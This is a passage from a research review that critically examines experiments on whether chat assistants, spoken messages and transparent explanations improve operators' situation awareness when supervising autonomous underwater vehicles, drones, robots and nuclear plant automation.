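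This could account for only part of the result. The study had just 19 wrong answers, a little over one per person, and some may have been mistakes rather than "don't know". Missing sources would also have lowered the SeeTrack count for people who said "don't know" after looking at the map. That would tend to make SeeTrack use rise with accuracy too, but the correlation between them was clearly negative. The missing rule is a reason to think 0.72 may be somewhat too high, but the open displays, the recorded map and the failed queries matter more.

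### Too many updates, at eight times the speed

Five participants liked the notifications, and one of them said they gave good awareness throughout the mission, especially together with SeeTrack. Another thought the chat would help operators confirm what they were seeing on the map and feel more confident in their decisions. This is a sensible use for the chat, but it draws on the same data as the map, so the two would agree even if a sensor was wrong.

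Two participants felt they sometimes got too much information. One of them praised the fault alerts but found some too wordy, and thought some status updates came too often, perhaps because the simulation was sped up. In the published sample conversation, MIRIAM sends an update when the vehicle sets off for the survey area, another when it arrives five minutes later, and a battery alert 18 minutes after that. At eight times normal speed, those gaps would shrink to 38 seconds and a little over two minutes. An operator working at normal speed might find the same messages welcome, or even too few.

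Participants also noticed that some information was missing. MIRIAM did not report that the vehicle was spiralling down to its survey depth, and it could announce a "general electric fault" but not explain what that meant. The researchers added both kinds of information to later versions. But the participants could spot these gaps because they knew the vehicle's normal behaviour and could see the map. Someone who relied only on the messages might not have noticed them.

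Robb and colleagues sped up the mission to make it harder to stay aware and to save the volunteers time. Both reasons are fair, since a mission with one vehicle can be slow. But an hour of the mission took only seven and a half minutes, so the quiet periods in which people stop paying attention almost disappeared. The study tested people receiving a lot of information in a short time, so its results cannot show what would happen over a whole shift.

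Novelty may also have affected the results. The chat was new to the participants and the tutorial covered how to use it, so they may have tried it more than they would after a month at work. They were also assessing a product that their employer was helping to develop. On the other hand, they had good reason to be attached to SeeTrack, so their use of the chat is more impressive. The researchers acknowledged the possible novelty effect and planned longer studies to check for it.

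### The case for experts without a comparison group

Robb and colleagues had good reasons for choosing experts. Novices would find the map and table unfamiliar, so without extensive training they would probably rely on the chat simply because it was in plain English. That would make comparing the two interfaces unfair to SeeTrack. Experts could also give more useful criticism, but there are few of them, and splitting 16 into two groups of eight would leave little chance of detecting a difference. The researchers therefore had everyone do the same task and looked for correlations.

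This explains why they did not use separate groups, but each person could have done one mission with the chat and a similar one without it, with half of them starting with the chat. If scores varied as much as in the actual study, and people's two scores had a correlation of about 0.5, this design would have had an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 8.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds of a question. It would have required a second mission of equal difficulty and more time from the same engineers.

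The participants were also experts in the control software because they had developed it, which is different from being responsible for a vehicle at sea. They knew what the readings meant and how Neptune chose its routes, so they probably needed less help than most operators would. Their high scores are weak evidence of how well a newcomer would do, or a pilot who knows the sea well but the software only a little.

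### What the later studies measured

Three later papers from the group relied on the same 16 people but sometimes stated the result more strongly than the evaluation allowed. In the sea trial paper, the group wrote in one place that MIRIAM had already been shown to improve awareness and in another, more accurately, that it was associated with better awareness. In 2019 Hastie and colleagues wrote that MIRIAM "can improve operator situation awareness", and in the 2020 paper the group extended this claim to updates and alerts.

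In later work from the same group, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues describe a version of MIRIAM that works with teams of drones, ground robots and underwater vehicles. It can advise an operator which robot to use, for example by ruling out one with a low battery or no camera when an area needs inspecting. This could help an operator who has several vehicles to keep track of, but the paper doesn't report a test of awareness with more than one.

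The follow-up experiments with robot teams used simulated emergencies on offshore platforms and measured other things. The 2019 experiment with 25 people, which compared high and low control, studied trust. A hidden experimenter also operated the robot assistant, a common way to try out a dialogue before building the software, so participants did not face the kind of misunderstanding that affected a fifth of the queries to MIRIAM. Hastie and colleagues noticed long pauses while everyone waited for the robots to move. They suggested that some social conversation might help supervisors stay focused during routine inspections, but did not test this.

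*Seeing eye to eye* (2023) reports a larger experiment, again with a hidden experimenter. Thirty-one people, all but one of them students, managed two drones and two wheeled robots during a fire. Each person did two sessions of about four minutes, one with an assistant that had a robotic head and one with the same voice coming from a smart speaker. The assistant announced events such as the fire being put out, answered questions and asked which robot to send.

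Trust scores were almost the same, at 83.6 out of 100 for the head and 83.0 for the speaker, although more people picked the head when asked which they would trust more in an emergency. Mental load, measured by pupil size, was higher with the head while people were inspecting the fire. The researchers measured performance by how quickly people chose which robots to use. They did not use success in putting out the fire because it depended largely on which robots people happened to choose.

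A quick choice does not show that someone knows where the robots are or what they can do. The researchers interpreted the extra time people spent looking at the head as a sign of engagement. But the map and the robots' camera views were on the display beside it, so a person looking at the head was not looking at either.

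## Do controlled trials of talking and texting agents show better awareness?

The MIRIAM evaluation had no group without a chat window, and it could not separate the effects of the system's unprompted messages from those of its answers. *Can we talk?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2021), an experiment at Coventry University, avoided both problems. Its 24 participants did the same task with no messages, with text messages and with spoken messages. They could not ask the software anything, so any benefit had to come from the messages.

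### One task, three kinds of message

The researchers rebuilt the control task that Endsley and Kaber used in 1999. Coloured squares drift from the edge of a radar-like screen toward the centre, up to five at a time. Participants have to clear each one before it reaches the centre or hits another. Small squares take two seconds to clear and large ones six. Small ones generally earn more points, while large ones carry a larger penalty if they get through.

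The participants were university staff and students with no experience of air traffic control. They worked in four groups of six, each with a different level of automation:

| Level | Who does what | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | The person chooses and clears squares | Warnings |
| Playbook | The person chooses and the software clears | Warnings, how to deal with them, acknowledgements |
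| Decision support | The software suggests strategies, the person picks one and the software carries it out | The same, plus advice on strategy |
| Supervision | The software does everything and the person can override it | Reports of what the software is doing and why |

Each participant did three ten-minute trials, one with each kind of message, in varying order. Messages came about once a minute. The text messages had the same wording as the spoken ones and stayed on the screen for as long as the speech would have lasted. Each trial included three freeze probes, and afterwards participants rated their workload and how much the software felt like a teammate.

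People cleared an average of 13.74 squares a minute with speech and 13.25 without messages, a gain of just under 4%, but their points did not rise significantly. Neither workload ratings nor overall awareness differed between the three conditions. Comprehension scores varied somewhat, but no two conditions differed reliably, and the pattern contradicted the researchers' prediction.

Speech had a larger effect on how people felt about the software. They rated teamwork about a third higher with speech than without messages, while text made no difference. Twenty of the 24 participants preferred the spoken version.

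### A memory test that nearly everyone failed

The awareness result is weak evidence either way. Participants left 70% of the freeze questions unanswered and got only 28% of the others right, so the average score was about 8%, or 2.2 facts per pause. If spoken messages had helped people remember a fifth more, the average would have risen to about 2.6, a difference that would be hard to detect when the standard deviation was 2.3.

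The questions covered details such as the colour, size, reward, penalty, distance and speed of the squares on the screen, which is a lot to keep in mind when up to five are moving.

Bogg and colleagues reasonably set these scores aside as unreliable. But they then argued that the better performance was a sign of better awareness, since the two should go together: "if not the case, why all the research on how to improve SA?" This assumes what the experiment was supposed to test. Awareness and performance usually have a correlation of about 0.26, which is too weak to infer better awareness from a 4% gain in performance. The gain may have come simply from a voice making people hurry. People in the manual group, whose only messages were warnings, worked about 6% faster with speech.

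### Six people counted as sixty

Even the performance gain is less certain than it looks. The researchers split each trial into ten one-minute samples and analysed the samples as if each came from a different person, so a group of six counted as 60. But someone who does well with a voice will probably do well in most of the ten minutes. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the variance of the average by:

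1 + (m − 1) × r

Here *m* is the number of samples per person, and *r* is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people, in this case in how much the voice helps them. The true value of *r* is unknown, but even if it were only 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. The published p-value for speech against no messages is 0.022, so a difference this large would rarely occur by chance. The correction would raise the p-value to about 0.2, which is not significant.

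The workload analysis did not have this problem, because each person gave one rating per trial. The two later experiments in Bogg's thesis also treated repeated samples as separate cases, so their small differences need the same caution.

### The group that only watched

The supervision group's task was the closest to monitoring an autonomous vehicle. The software reported what it was doing and why, but the messages had no detectable effect on how many squares were cleared, which ones were cleared, or how many points were earned. Participants mostly left the software alone.

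The task made a difference unlikely. The software followed fixed rules, so unless someone overrode it, the results would be the same whatever people had heard. It also never broke down, so the experiment could not show whether people who had heard the reports would notice a failure sooner. With only six people in the group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The experiment therefore offers no evidence that updates help supervisors when the software fails, which is when they most need help, but it does not prove that updates are useless.

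People in this group still rated the software significantly higher on teamwork than people in the playbook group, who chose every square themselves. This suggests that operators can feel like part of a team even when they contribute very little to it.

### Spoken advice and riskier choices

In the decision-support group, the software sometimes suggested going for small, high-scoring squares when all the squares were still far from the centre. This was riskier than clearing the most dangerous squares first. Participants followed 53% of these suggestions when they came as text and 75% when they came as speech.

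Bogg and colleagues thought people trusted the voice more. But people were watching moving squares and may also have missed some of the text, which disappeared after a few seconds. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, though they have different implications for design. Speech corrected a weakness of the display if people were missing the text, but if they had read and ignored it, speech only made the same advice more persuasive.

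Bogg's thesis also reports that participants abandoned 66% of the recommendations they accepted, in favour of their own strategy, within eight seconds of accepting them. Bogg took this as a sign that they still used their own judgement. They may also have changed course because the situation had changed, since eight seconds is long enough to clear four small squares. All of these figures come from six people.

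### Having the operator speak

Almost all the participants had complained they could not remember details of the squares. Bogg suspected they knew more than they could put into words, and designed a second experiment in which participants had to speak. The idea came from *shisa kanko*, a Japanese safety practice in which workers point at things and name them aloud.

Twenty-six people did two 11-minute trials at the playbook level. In one, they chose squares with the keyboard and the software was silent. In the other, they gave spoken instructions that included each square's number and colour, and the software's spoken replies included the square's colour and size.

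Average recall at the freeze probes rose from 13% to 17%, or about one more fact out of 25. The improvement came from the two things people had heard aloud, with scores rising from 32% to 42% for colour and from 18% to 24% for size. Scores for distance, speed, reward, penalty and time left did not change reliably. Recall for squares that participants had not yet selected fell from 14% to 11%. This drop was not significant, but Bogg warned that talking about some things might mask others. An operator discussing one vehicle's battery might similarly lose track of another vehicle.

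At some pauses, participants answered an easier kind of question, picking which of four pictures matched their screen just before the pause. They were right 84% of the time in the silent trial and 86% in the spoken one, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Whether participants seemed to know very little or a great deal therefore depended on the type of question.

The gain in recall could have come from speaking or from listening, because the software spoke only in the trial where the participants did. Bogg credited the participants' own speech because the first experiment had found no effect of the software's voice on awareness. But that finding came from the test that nearly everyone failed. Scores rose by about a third both for size, which only the software said aloud, and for colour, which the participants said too, so hearing may have helped as much as speaking.

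Participants also performed worse when they spoke. They cleared fewer squares, earned fewer points and let squares get closer to the centre. Bogg saw this as a safer way of working, because people gave priority to large squares near the centre. But giving instructions aloud takes time, and someone who has fallen behind has to deal with the nearest squares first, so participants could have behaved this way without having become more careful.

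### Adding reasons to spoken messages

In the third experiment, 36 people working at home during the pandemic restrictions of winter 2020 monitored simulated drones over the English West Midlands for illegal flights. They could contact a suspicious drone, send another drone to intercept it, or mark it on the map with a "geofence" that warned the security services and other users.

In each ten-minute trial, the software flagged 11 incidents and recommended what to do. In one trial, its advice appeared only on the screen. In another, it also spoke the advice briefly. In another, the spoken advice included a reason, for example that there was still time to contact the drone.

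| While the software was reliable | Screen only | Brief speech | Speech with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts correct at each freeze probe | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Recommendations followed | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Participants' own actions, per recommendation | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Spoken warnings cut off | – | 65% | 87% |

Awareness did not differ significantly between the three versions. This result is more informative than the first experiment's null result, because people answered enough questions for an improvement to show. Total scores did not differ either. With speech, people followed more of the advice, took fewer actions of their own, and opened fewer of the pages with details of each drone.

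Bogg interpreted the drop in page views as a gain in efficiency, since people kept the same awareness with less effort. The drop could equally mean that they were checking less before they acted, which did no harm while all the advice was good.

Near the end of each person's last trial, the software announced a sensor fault, and two of its next four recommendations were wrong. People who had been hearing reasons for the recommendations then followed only 51% of them, while those who heard brief speech still followed about three-quarters. Bogg concluded that the reasons had kept trust at a suitable level. However, errors and penalties rose in all three versions, and people who heard reasons were no better at telling which recommendations were wrong. People choosing at random would also follow about half the advice, including one of the two wrong recommendations on average. The version with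 reasons also gave a longer warning about the fault, which may be why people became more cautious. Only about a dozen people experienced the fault with each version.

The trials also unintentionally tested how people deal with events the software does not mention. In each trial, 14 other drones flew past without a recommendation, although participants could earn points by acting on some of them. Participants acted on only 21% of these drones, and about half of those actions were on drones that could not earn them points. These figures were nearly the same with and without speech. People mostly waited for the software to point out a problem, and better-worded messages did not lead them to find problems it did not mention.

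All but one participant preferred a spoken version; 17 chose brief speech and 13 chose speech with reasons. Because people cut off so many of the long warnings, Bogg suggested giving spoken reasons only when operators ask for them and keeping a written record of every message.

### Pushing and pulling information

Researchers say that team members push information when they send it before anyone asks, and pull it when they ask for it. Alerts and updates push information to the operator, and questions pull it from the system. Pulling lets operators choose what they hear and when, but they have to know there is something to ask about, and the Southampton team at first did not.

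*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) studied both kinds of exchange in crews flying a simulated drone. Each crew's navigator, pilot and photographer communicated by text chat. For each target, the navigator had to send the pilot its details, the pilot and photographer had to agree on a height and speed, and the photographer had to confirm when the picture was good. If any of this came late, the drone could reach the target before the crew was ready.

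Thirty crews (70 participants) flew five missions of up to 40 minutes each. Ten crews had a synthetic pilot, a program based on a model of human memory and attention. Ten had an inexperienced human pilot. In the other ten, a trained experimenter flew the drone and followed a script for sharing and requesting information at the right time.

| Average | Synthetic pilot | Inexperienced pilot | Experimenter |
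|---|---|---|---|
| Status updates within the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Team score, out of 1,000 | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |

Crews with the synthetic pilot volunteered the least information about their current status and had to repeat requests more often. They scored about as well overall as crews with an inexperienced pilot, but they took longer at each target, where crew members depended on one another most.

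The researchers measured team awareness by occasionally introducing a surprise, such as a new target, and recording whether the crew dealt with it. The experimenter's crews had about four times the odds of success of crews with an inexperienced pilot, and about seven times the odds of crews with the synthetic pilot. The difference between crews with the synthetic pilot and those with an inexperienced pilot was not significant. This test is closer to real work than questions about coloured squares, but like other performance measures, it reflects skill as well as awareness.

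Cooke and colleagues concluded that crews with the synthetic pilot did more pulling (asking for information) than pushing (sending it unasked). Their counts clearly show the lack of pushing, but the evidence for extra pulling is mixed. These crews repeated more requests, yet in the first mission they asked about one another's status only 5.5 times, compared with 14.2 times in crews with an inexperienced pilot. Over the five missions, such questions became less frequent in the all-human crews, which is consistent with people learning to send information before anyone asked, but their number hardly changed in crews with the synthetic pilot.

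In a 2017 analysis, Demir and his colleagues found that pushing correlated more strongly with good team performance than pulling did, both in all-human crews and in those with a synthetic member. This correlation may arise partly because crews that are handling the task well have more time to send updates.

The crews with the experimenter as a pilot are stronger evidence, because the researchers decided what that pilot would do. But the experimenter was an expert at the task, and the script included questions as well as updates. Part of the benefit may have come from the experimenter asking the other pilots for the right information just before it was needed. A conversational interface could do this too, for example by asking an operator to confirm the recovery point before the vehicle starts its return.

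The synthetic pilot also had trouble with language. Participants received message templates and a warning to avoid abbreviations and misspellings. In four missions the synthetic pilot stopped interacting with its crew, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. Some of the repeated requests may therefore have come from messages it could not understand rather than from a failure to volunteer information.

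People may also communicate differently with a machine. The same researchers tested this with 20 all-human crews, half of whom believed that their pilot was a computer. The belief made no significant difference to the number of messages or to team performance. A difference may appear during failures, however. *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, by Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, compared pairs of people with pairs made up of a person and a supposed AI, played by a member of the research team. When conditions got worse, the human pairs sent more information before being asked and trusted each other more, while both measures fell in the pairs with the supposed AI. If the same happens in real supervision, operators and machines will exchange less information when they need more of it.

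Another of the drone experiments compared speech with text chat in 20 all-human crews. Scores were slightly higher with speech in every mission, but the difference was not significant. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a text message, and crews that opened messages sooner performed better. In a task this fast, such a delay could make a crew miss a photograph.

### When the robot asks the questions

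Operators who can question a machine may not do so. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2003 experiment by Terrence Fong and colleagues in which people guided a robot through a congested area. The person and the robot could ask each other questions. Most participants answered the robot, though some finished what they were doing first, but none asked it anything. They said they could tell how it was doing by watching it. When the researchers asked why they had not used the questions, they found that the participants had misunderstood how the robot worked.

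This is a serious problem for the idea that question-and-answer dialogue will keep operators aware, because people who misunderstand a machine may feel no need to check their understanding. MIRIAM's users asked many questions, but an experimenter had just given them questions to answer.

A robot that starts the exchange avoids this difficulty. In the US Army Research Laboratory's own experiment, 32 people aged 18 to 26 watched a road while a simulated robot searched a building. Whenever someone entered the area, the robot asked the participant to confirm its judgement of whether that person was dangerous and what they were doing. If the participant said the judgement was wrong, the robot offered three alternatives, one of which was always right.

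The robot accepted each correction without comment for half the participants, while for the others it reviewed the correction and said whether it agreed. Everyone did one trial in which a person or vehicle appeared about every ten seconds and another in which one appeared about every five. The amount of traffic affected performance more than the robot's communication style did, although style had some effect on response times and workload.

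Both groups had two-way communication, so the comparison cannot show whether two-way communication is better than one-way messages. It does suggest that an operator's other work matters more than the details of how a robot phrases its messages. The method is still promising for supervision, because operators have to look at the scene to confirm a judgement, but not to read an update. However, the robot directs the operator's attention to cases it is uncertain about, so it will not ask about a person it has not noticed at all.

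### Drones that state what they can do

The most favourable results for awareness come from a different kind of message, one that describes what a drone can do. *Management of multiple heterogeneous unmanned aerial vehicles through capability transparency* (Chen, 2016) reports trials in Australia and France of an interface that gave operators this information for each of several drones. The intended uses included search and rescue, where an operator has to decide which drone to send. When the drones communicated their capabilities in text, operators had a lower workload, better awareness and more trust in the drones, and they performed better.

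A drone's capabilities change much less often than its position or battery level. An operator who learns which drones can plan their own way round an obstacle can use this for the rest of the mission to predict what each drone will do. This supports projection and could reduce the number of questions the operator needs to ask. But operators still need current information to know when a drone that can avoid obstacles has just failed to do so, and the other trials give little evidence that talking or texting agents improved operators' grasp of such information.

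The main experiments compare as follows. None kept people at the task for longer than 40 minutes at a stretch.

| Study | People | Time on task | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogg and colleagues | 24 | Three 10-minute trials | No messages, text or speech | Recall at freeze probes | No difference, with about 8% correct |
| Bogg, speaking aloud | 26 | Two 11-minute trials | Silence or speech in both directions | Recall at freeze probes | Rose from 13% to 17%, but fewer squares cleared |
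| Bogg, adding reasons | 36 | Three trials of about 10 minutes | Screen only, brief speech or speech with reasons | Freeze probes | No significant difference |
| Cooke and colleagues, synthetic pilot | 70, in 30 crews | Five missions of up to 40 minutes | Synthetic, inexperienced or expert pilot | Response to surprises | Expert best, no significant difference between the others |
| Cooke and colleagues, speech or chat | 60, in 20 crews | Missions of up to 40 minutes | Speech or text between people | Team score | No significant difference |
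| Wright and colleagues | 32 | Two trials | Robot accepts corrections or replies to them | Task performance | Traffic mattered more than style |

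## Does it help to say why as well as what?

An operator who is told only that a vehicle is surfacing has to work out why, as the Southampton team had to when its submarine came up early. Designers can make the system more transparent by adding the reason to the message, along with a forecast of what will happen next.

The best-known guide to transparency is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. An agent is a machine or program that pursues goals on its own. The model adapts Endsley's three levels of awareness to the information an agent provides. At the lowest level, the agent reports its current state and actions. The middle level adds its reasoning, and the highest adds its predictions and how uncertain they are. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a display that showed the current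 resources of a robot accompanying soldiers, then the robot's priorities, then how its choices would affect its resources later.

Suppose that a submarine surfaces early because it has run out of time to calibrate its compass. The same message at the three levels might be:

| Level | Message | Awareness it should support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current action | "Surfacing now." | Perception |
| 2. Reason | "Surfacing now. Time ran out before the compass calibration finished." | Comprehension |
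| 3. Expected outcome, with uncertainty | "Surfacing now. Time ran out before the compass calibration finished. Headings may be wrong by up to 5 degrees. At worst, the planned 90 km run would end about 8 km off target." | Projection |

The 5 degrees are invented, but the 8 km follow from them. A straight run that starts on the wrong heading misses its target by:

miss = 2 × distance × sin(heading error ÷ 2) = 2 × 90 × sin(2.5°) ≈ 7.9 km

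An operator who read the third version would probably not order the run. To make the same decision, an operator who read only the first would have to remember how long a calibration takes and suspect that this one had failed.

The levels are harder to separate in practice. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) points out that designers have put the same kind of information at different levels in different interfaces, even within the laboratory that promoted the model. Each level also includes everything below it, so a higher level nearly always means a longer message. If people do better with the third version, the forecast may have helped, or they may just have benefited from more information.

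### Seventeen experiments with mixed results

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, about half of them military. Each compared less transparent with more transparent automation and had between 10 and 176 participants. Twelve experiments used non-experts, typically students or local residents. Only four used people with relevant experience, with nuclear operators in one, airline pilots in another and car drivers in two.

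Nine of the 17 studies measured awareness. Some found that transparency improved it, others found no effect, and none found harm. Transparency probably helps in some settings, because if it never made any difference, chance should have produced some harmful results as well as good ones. But researchers may also be less likely to publish harmful results. The studies that found an improvement include the trials in which drones described their capabilities, which is different from giving a reason for a particular action.

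Some of the null results probably occurred because people could already guess the reasons they were given. In a 2020 experiment by Guznov and colleagues, people supervised a robot finding its way along a track. One version of the robot reported what it saw and did, for example "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". Another version also gave the reason for turning, "in order to avoid a collision". Giving the reason did not improve awareness or performance, and it increased workload ratings.

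The benefit also seems to depend on the person's job:

| The person's job | Experiments | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the machine's proposals | 6 | People generally got better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, with no rise in workload. Only one experiment measured awareness. |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Awareness, workload and performance tended to improve, with exceptions. |
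| Only watch | 6 | There was no clear pattern, and almost no data on performance. |

An operator on a long mission does all three jobs but spends most of the time watching, which is the job with the least evidence that giving reasons helps. Reasons may be more useful when the operator has to approve a change of route, because the operator can check the proposal against them.

### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

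The most realistic tests are the three experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which used licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant.

The first two concerned small automatic functions spread around the plant, such as controllers that hold a reading steady and interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the more transparent versions, the screens showed each function's activity beside the equipment it affected. Other displays gave details of the controllers and automatic programs, and some information was spoken. With these versions, operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations in the plant and completed more of their tasks. They also rated the work less complex.

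The effect on awareness depended on what the system told operators. In the first experiment, the feedback identified the failed equipment but not the cause, and operators did not rate their awareness any higher than with the traditional screens. The second experiment compared three conditions: no spoken feedback, speech that reported only the failure, and speech that also gave the cause. Operators rated their awareness higher when the speech included the cause.

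This is the best evidence that adding "why" to a spoken message can help professionals. But both experiments used SART, which relies on self-ratings, so the improvement could partly mean that the work felt easier. That is probably not the whole explanation, because operators in the first experiment also found the work less complex but did not rate their awareness higher.

The third experiment was the 2009 study in which automation started up the whole plant while operators dealt with failures. The extra displays showed operators which step the automation was carrying out, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. Operators without these displays had to infer what the automation was doing from the plant's readings.

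The displays gave operators more information about the agent running the plant but did not improve their awareness, measured this time by a test of how well they kept an overview of the process. Workload and task success did not change either. Operators with the displays noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often.

Skraaning and colleagues later cited this experiment as a case in which transparency overloaded and distracted operators. Distraction fits the results better than overload, since the operators did not report a higher workload. Similarly, someone supervising a submarine could follow the software's list of completed steps and miss a depth reading that did not fit.

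Automation that nobody can see is a more serious danger. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which faulty sensor readings caused a flight control function called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down. The crews had no display showing that MCAS was acting, and Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and the pilots' training for the new model. By some accounts, the company told pilots about MCAS only after the first crash. Even a message at the lowest level, stating that MCAS was moving the stabiliser, would have given the crews some information to act on. MCAS was one automatic component of a larger system, like the functions in the first two nuclear experiments, and transparency has worked best for components of this kind.

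Yet people would not want a message about every automatic correction. A car's electronic stability control silently corrects for lost grip, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to explain each correction to the driver. But Boeing also thought MCAS would work reliably in the background, and designers have to decide which functions to explain before they know which ones will fail.

### Drones that gave reasons for their errors

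Crews in the nuclear experiments had professional knowledge to help them interpret a reason. *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency* (Bond, Glenister and colleagues, 2021) tested spoken information on people without that background. The experiment ran between January and March 2020 as part of research on training crews for a US Navy patrol aircraft.

Forty-five people played a game in which they caught particular fish with the help of five drones. They gave spoken orders to two of the drones, while the other three reported the size, pattern and movement of fish. A sea monster wandered around the area and blocked the drones' sensors. The participants worked in three groups of 14 to 16, each with a different level of transparency. When a drone could not drop its line, it reported:

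- **Low:** "Error."
- **Medium:** "Error, Deployment."
- **High:** "Error, Deployment, out of spotted bait."

The low level also left out which drone sent the message, from where and when. These levels therefore do not match those of the Army model. The medium level mostly made the report of what had happened more specific, and the example at the high level gave the reason.

Bond and colleagues tested awareness with freeze-probe questions and found that transparency made no significant difference to it or to how well people fished. Workload was significantly higher at the high transparency level than at the low level, particularly for mental demand and time pressure. The medium level did not differ significantly from either. Bond and colleagues thought constant long messages were the likely cause of the higher workload, because participants had to keep listening and wait for a gap before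 giving an order.

The experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement in awareness. With about 15 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was large, about one standard deviation. The game may also have been too hard, since participants rarely caught all the fish they were sent for. Still, the workload result shows a drawback of spoken reasons. Unlike written reasons, which the operator can skip, they occupy the channel the operator needs for giving orders.

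A separate part of the experiment had a clearer result. It compared participants who wrote their own wording for the commands before they started with participants who learned a fixed set. Those who wrote their own scored 0.57 for fishing accuracy, compared with 0.39 for the others, made fewer errors in speaking and needed fewer reminders. Bond and colleagues suggest that writing the commands taught people how the drones worked. However, technical problems removed six people from the group that wrote its own commands, so the two groups may not be fully comparable. If the suggestion is right, preparation before a mission could provide some of the understanding that designers try to supply through explanations during it.

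### One reason or several?

Because the link to shore is poor, an underwater vehicle's software often cannot give an operator the reason for an action with certainty. The Heriot-Watt group studied how an interface should present explanations in this situation. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) extended their chat assistant, MIRIAM, to answer "why" and "why not" questions.

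The researchers had a specialist watch recorded missions and explain aloud what the vehicle was doing. From this they built a decision tree that linked each behaviour to its possible reasons. When an operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling up, MIRIAM compares the tree with the mission data received so far. It might answer that the vehicle is getting a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth, both with medium confidence (40% to 80%). If the operator asks again after more data arrive, it may be able to confirm the GPS fix with high confidence (above 80%).

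These reasons come from a specialist's account of the vehicle's behaviour, so the method works with any control software, including software whose reasoning nobody can read. But the account may fit the behaviour without matching the software's actual reasoning.

The explanations varied in completeness, which is how many of the possible reasons they included, and soundness, which is how much detail they gave about each reason. For example, "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix" is less sound than a version that adds that the fix is for better survey data. The 21 participants, who worked on software for underwater vehicles, watched videos of three missions online. They were split into groups of seven, and each group saw one style of explanation.

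| Average rating | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how these vehicles work, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Helped me understand what the vehicle was doing, out of 7 | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Worth reading, out of 7 | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust in the vehicle | 77% | 68% | 72% |

Only the two ratings of understanding differed significantly, and giving several brief reasons scored highest on both. A system that gives a single reason can seem inconsistent when new data point to a different one. If the Southampton team had received a list of possible reasons for the early surfacing, a failed calibration might have stayed on the list after the second attempt appeared to succeed.

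Chiyah Garcia and colleagues wanted to improve people's mental models, meaning their understanding of how the vehicle works and what it is doing. But they only asked participants whether the explanations had increased their understanding, and didn't test whether they had. A wrong explanation that was short and clear might have received the same ratings. The study also had no group that received no explanations.

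The statistics also look too favourable. With three groups of seven people, the published test result for the two understanding ratings combined would require almost no overlap between the groups' scores. The scores overlapped heavily, so the analysis probably counted each person's ratings of the three videos as separate data points.

Specialists may also prefer brief reasons because they can fill in the details themselves. Before the videos, participants had already rated their understanding of underwater vehicles at more than 6 out of 7. In an earlier study of song recommendations, which needed no expertise, people understood most when explanations were both complete and detailed. Detail may also help people who have time to learn, since by the third video, the group that saw one detailed reason gave the highest rating for understanding how the vehicles work.

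*Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, a later study by Robb, Liu and Hastie, came closer to testing what people understood. Online participants watched videos of robots that failed to complete an inspection. In some circumstances, explanations that included the mission's history raised trust and helped people keep an accurate mental model. Such explanations might most help operators who have been away from the screen, because they have missed the earlier events needed to understand the latest one.

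### Why do the results disagree?

The studies disagree partly because they used different awareness tests. In one experiment in the 2022 review, on missions combining a helicopter with drones, transparency improved scores on SAGAT, the freeze-probe test, but not on SART. The choice of test cannot explain all of the disagreement, though, because the first two nuclear experiments got different results even though both used SART, and Bond and colleagues found no benefit with freeze probes.

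Extra reading could plausibly add to workload, but only two experiments in the review found that transparency increased it. In Guznov's robot experiment, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical effort, which is strange because participants only had a few more words to read on a screen. In the other, people watching the robot that accompanied soldiers looked at its display for longer at a time, but their comprehension and projection improved. They may have learned more because they looked longer, though this becomes harmful when something else needs their attention.

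This may be what happened in the third nuclear experiment. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention. The displays are unlikely to be the only cause, because the first two experiments also had some dedicated displays and had good results. The third experiment also used a different kind of automation and a different awareness test. To isolate the effect of separate displays, researchers would have to give crews the same information about the same agent, either beside the plant's readings or on a separate screen.

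Attention could also explain why the US Army aviators understood and predicted less when they could see their automatic helper's reasons, since reading about the helper took time away from their other tasks. This result is more negative than any finding on awareness in the earlier review.

Whether a reason tells people something new probably matters as much as where it appears. The nuclear crews rated their awareness higher when they learned the cause of a fault, which they would otherwise have had to diagnose. The robot's remark about avoiding a collision gave people no new information. These experiments were very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it would favour giving reasons for unexpected events and leaving them out of routine updates.

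Stating how confident the machine is may add less than the Army model implies. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which people decided more accurately when to follow advice, and had a lower workload, when the advice was more transparent. Telling them whether the automation was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not make them more accurate. The experiment did not measure awareness.

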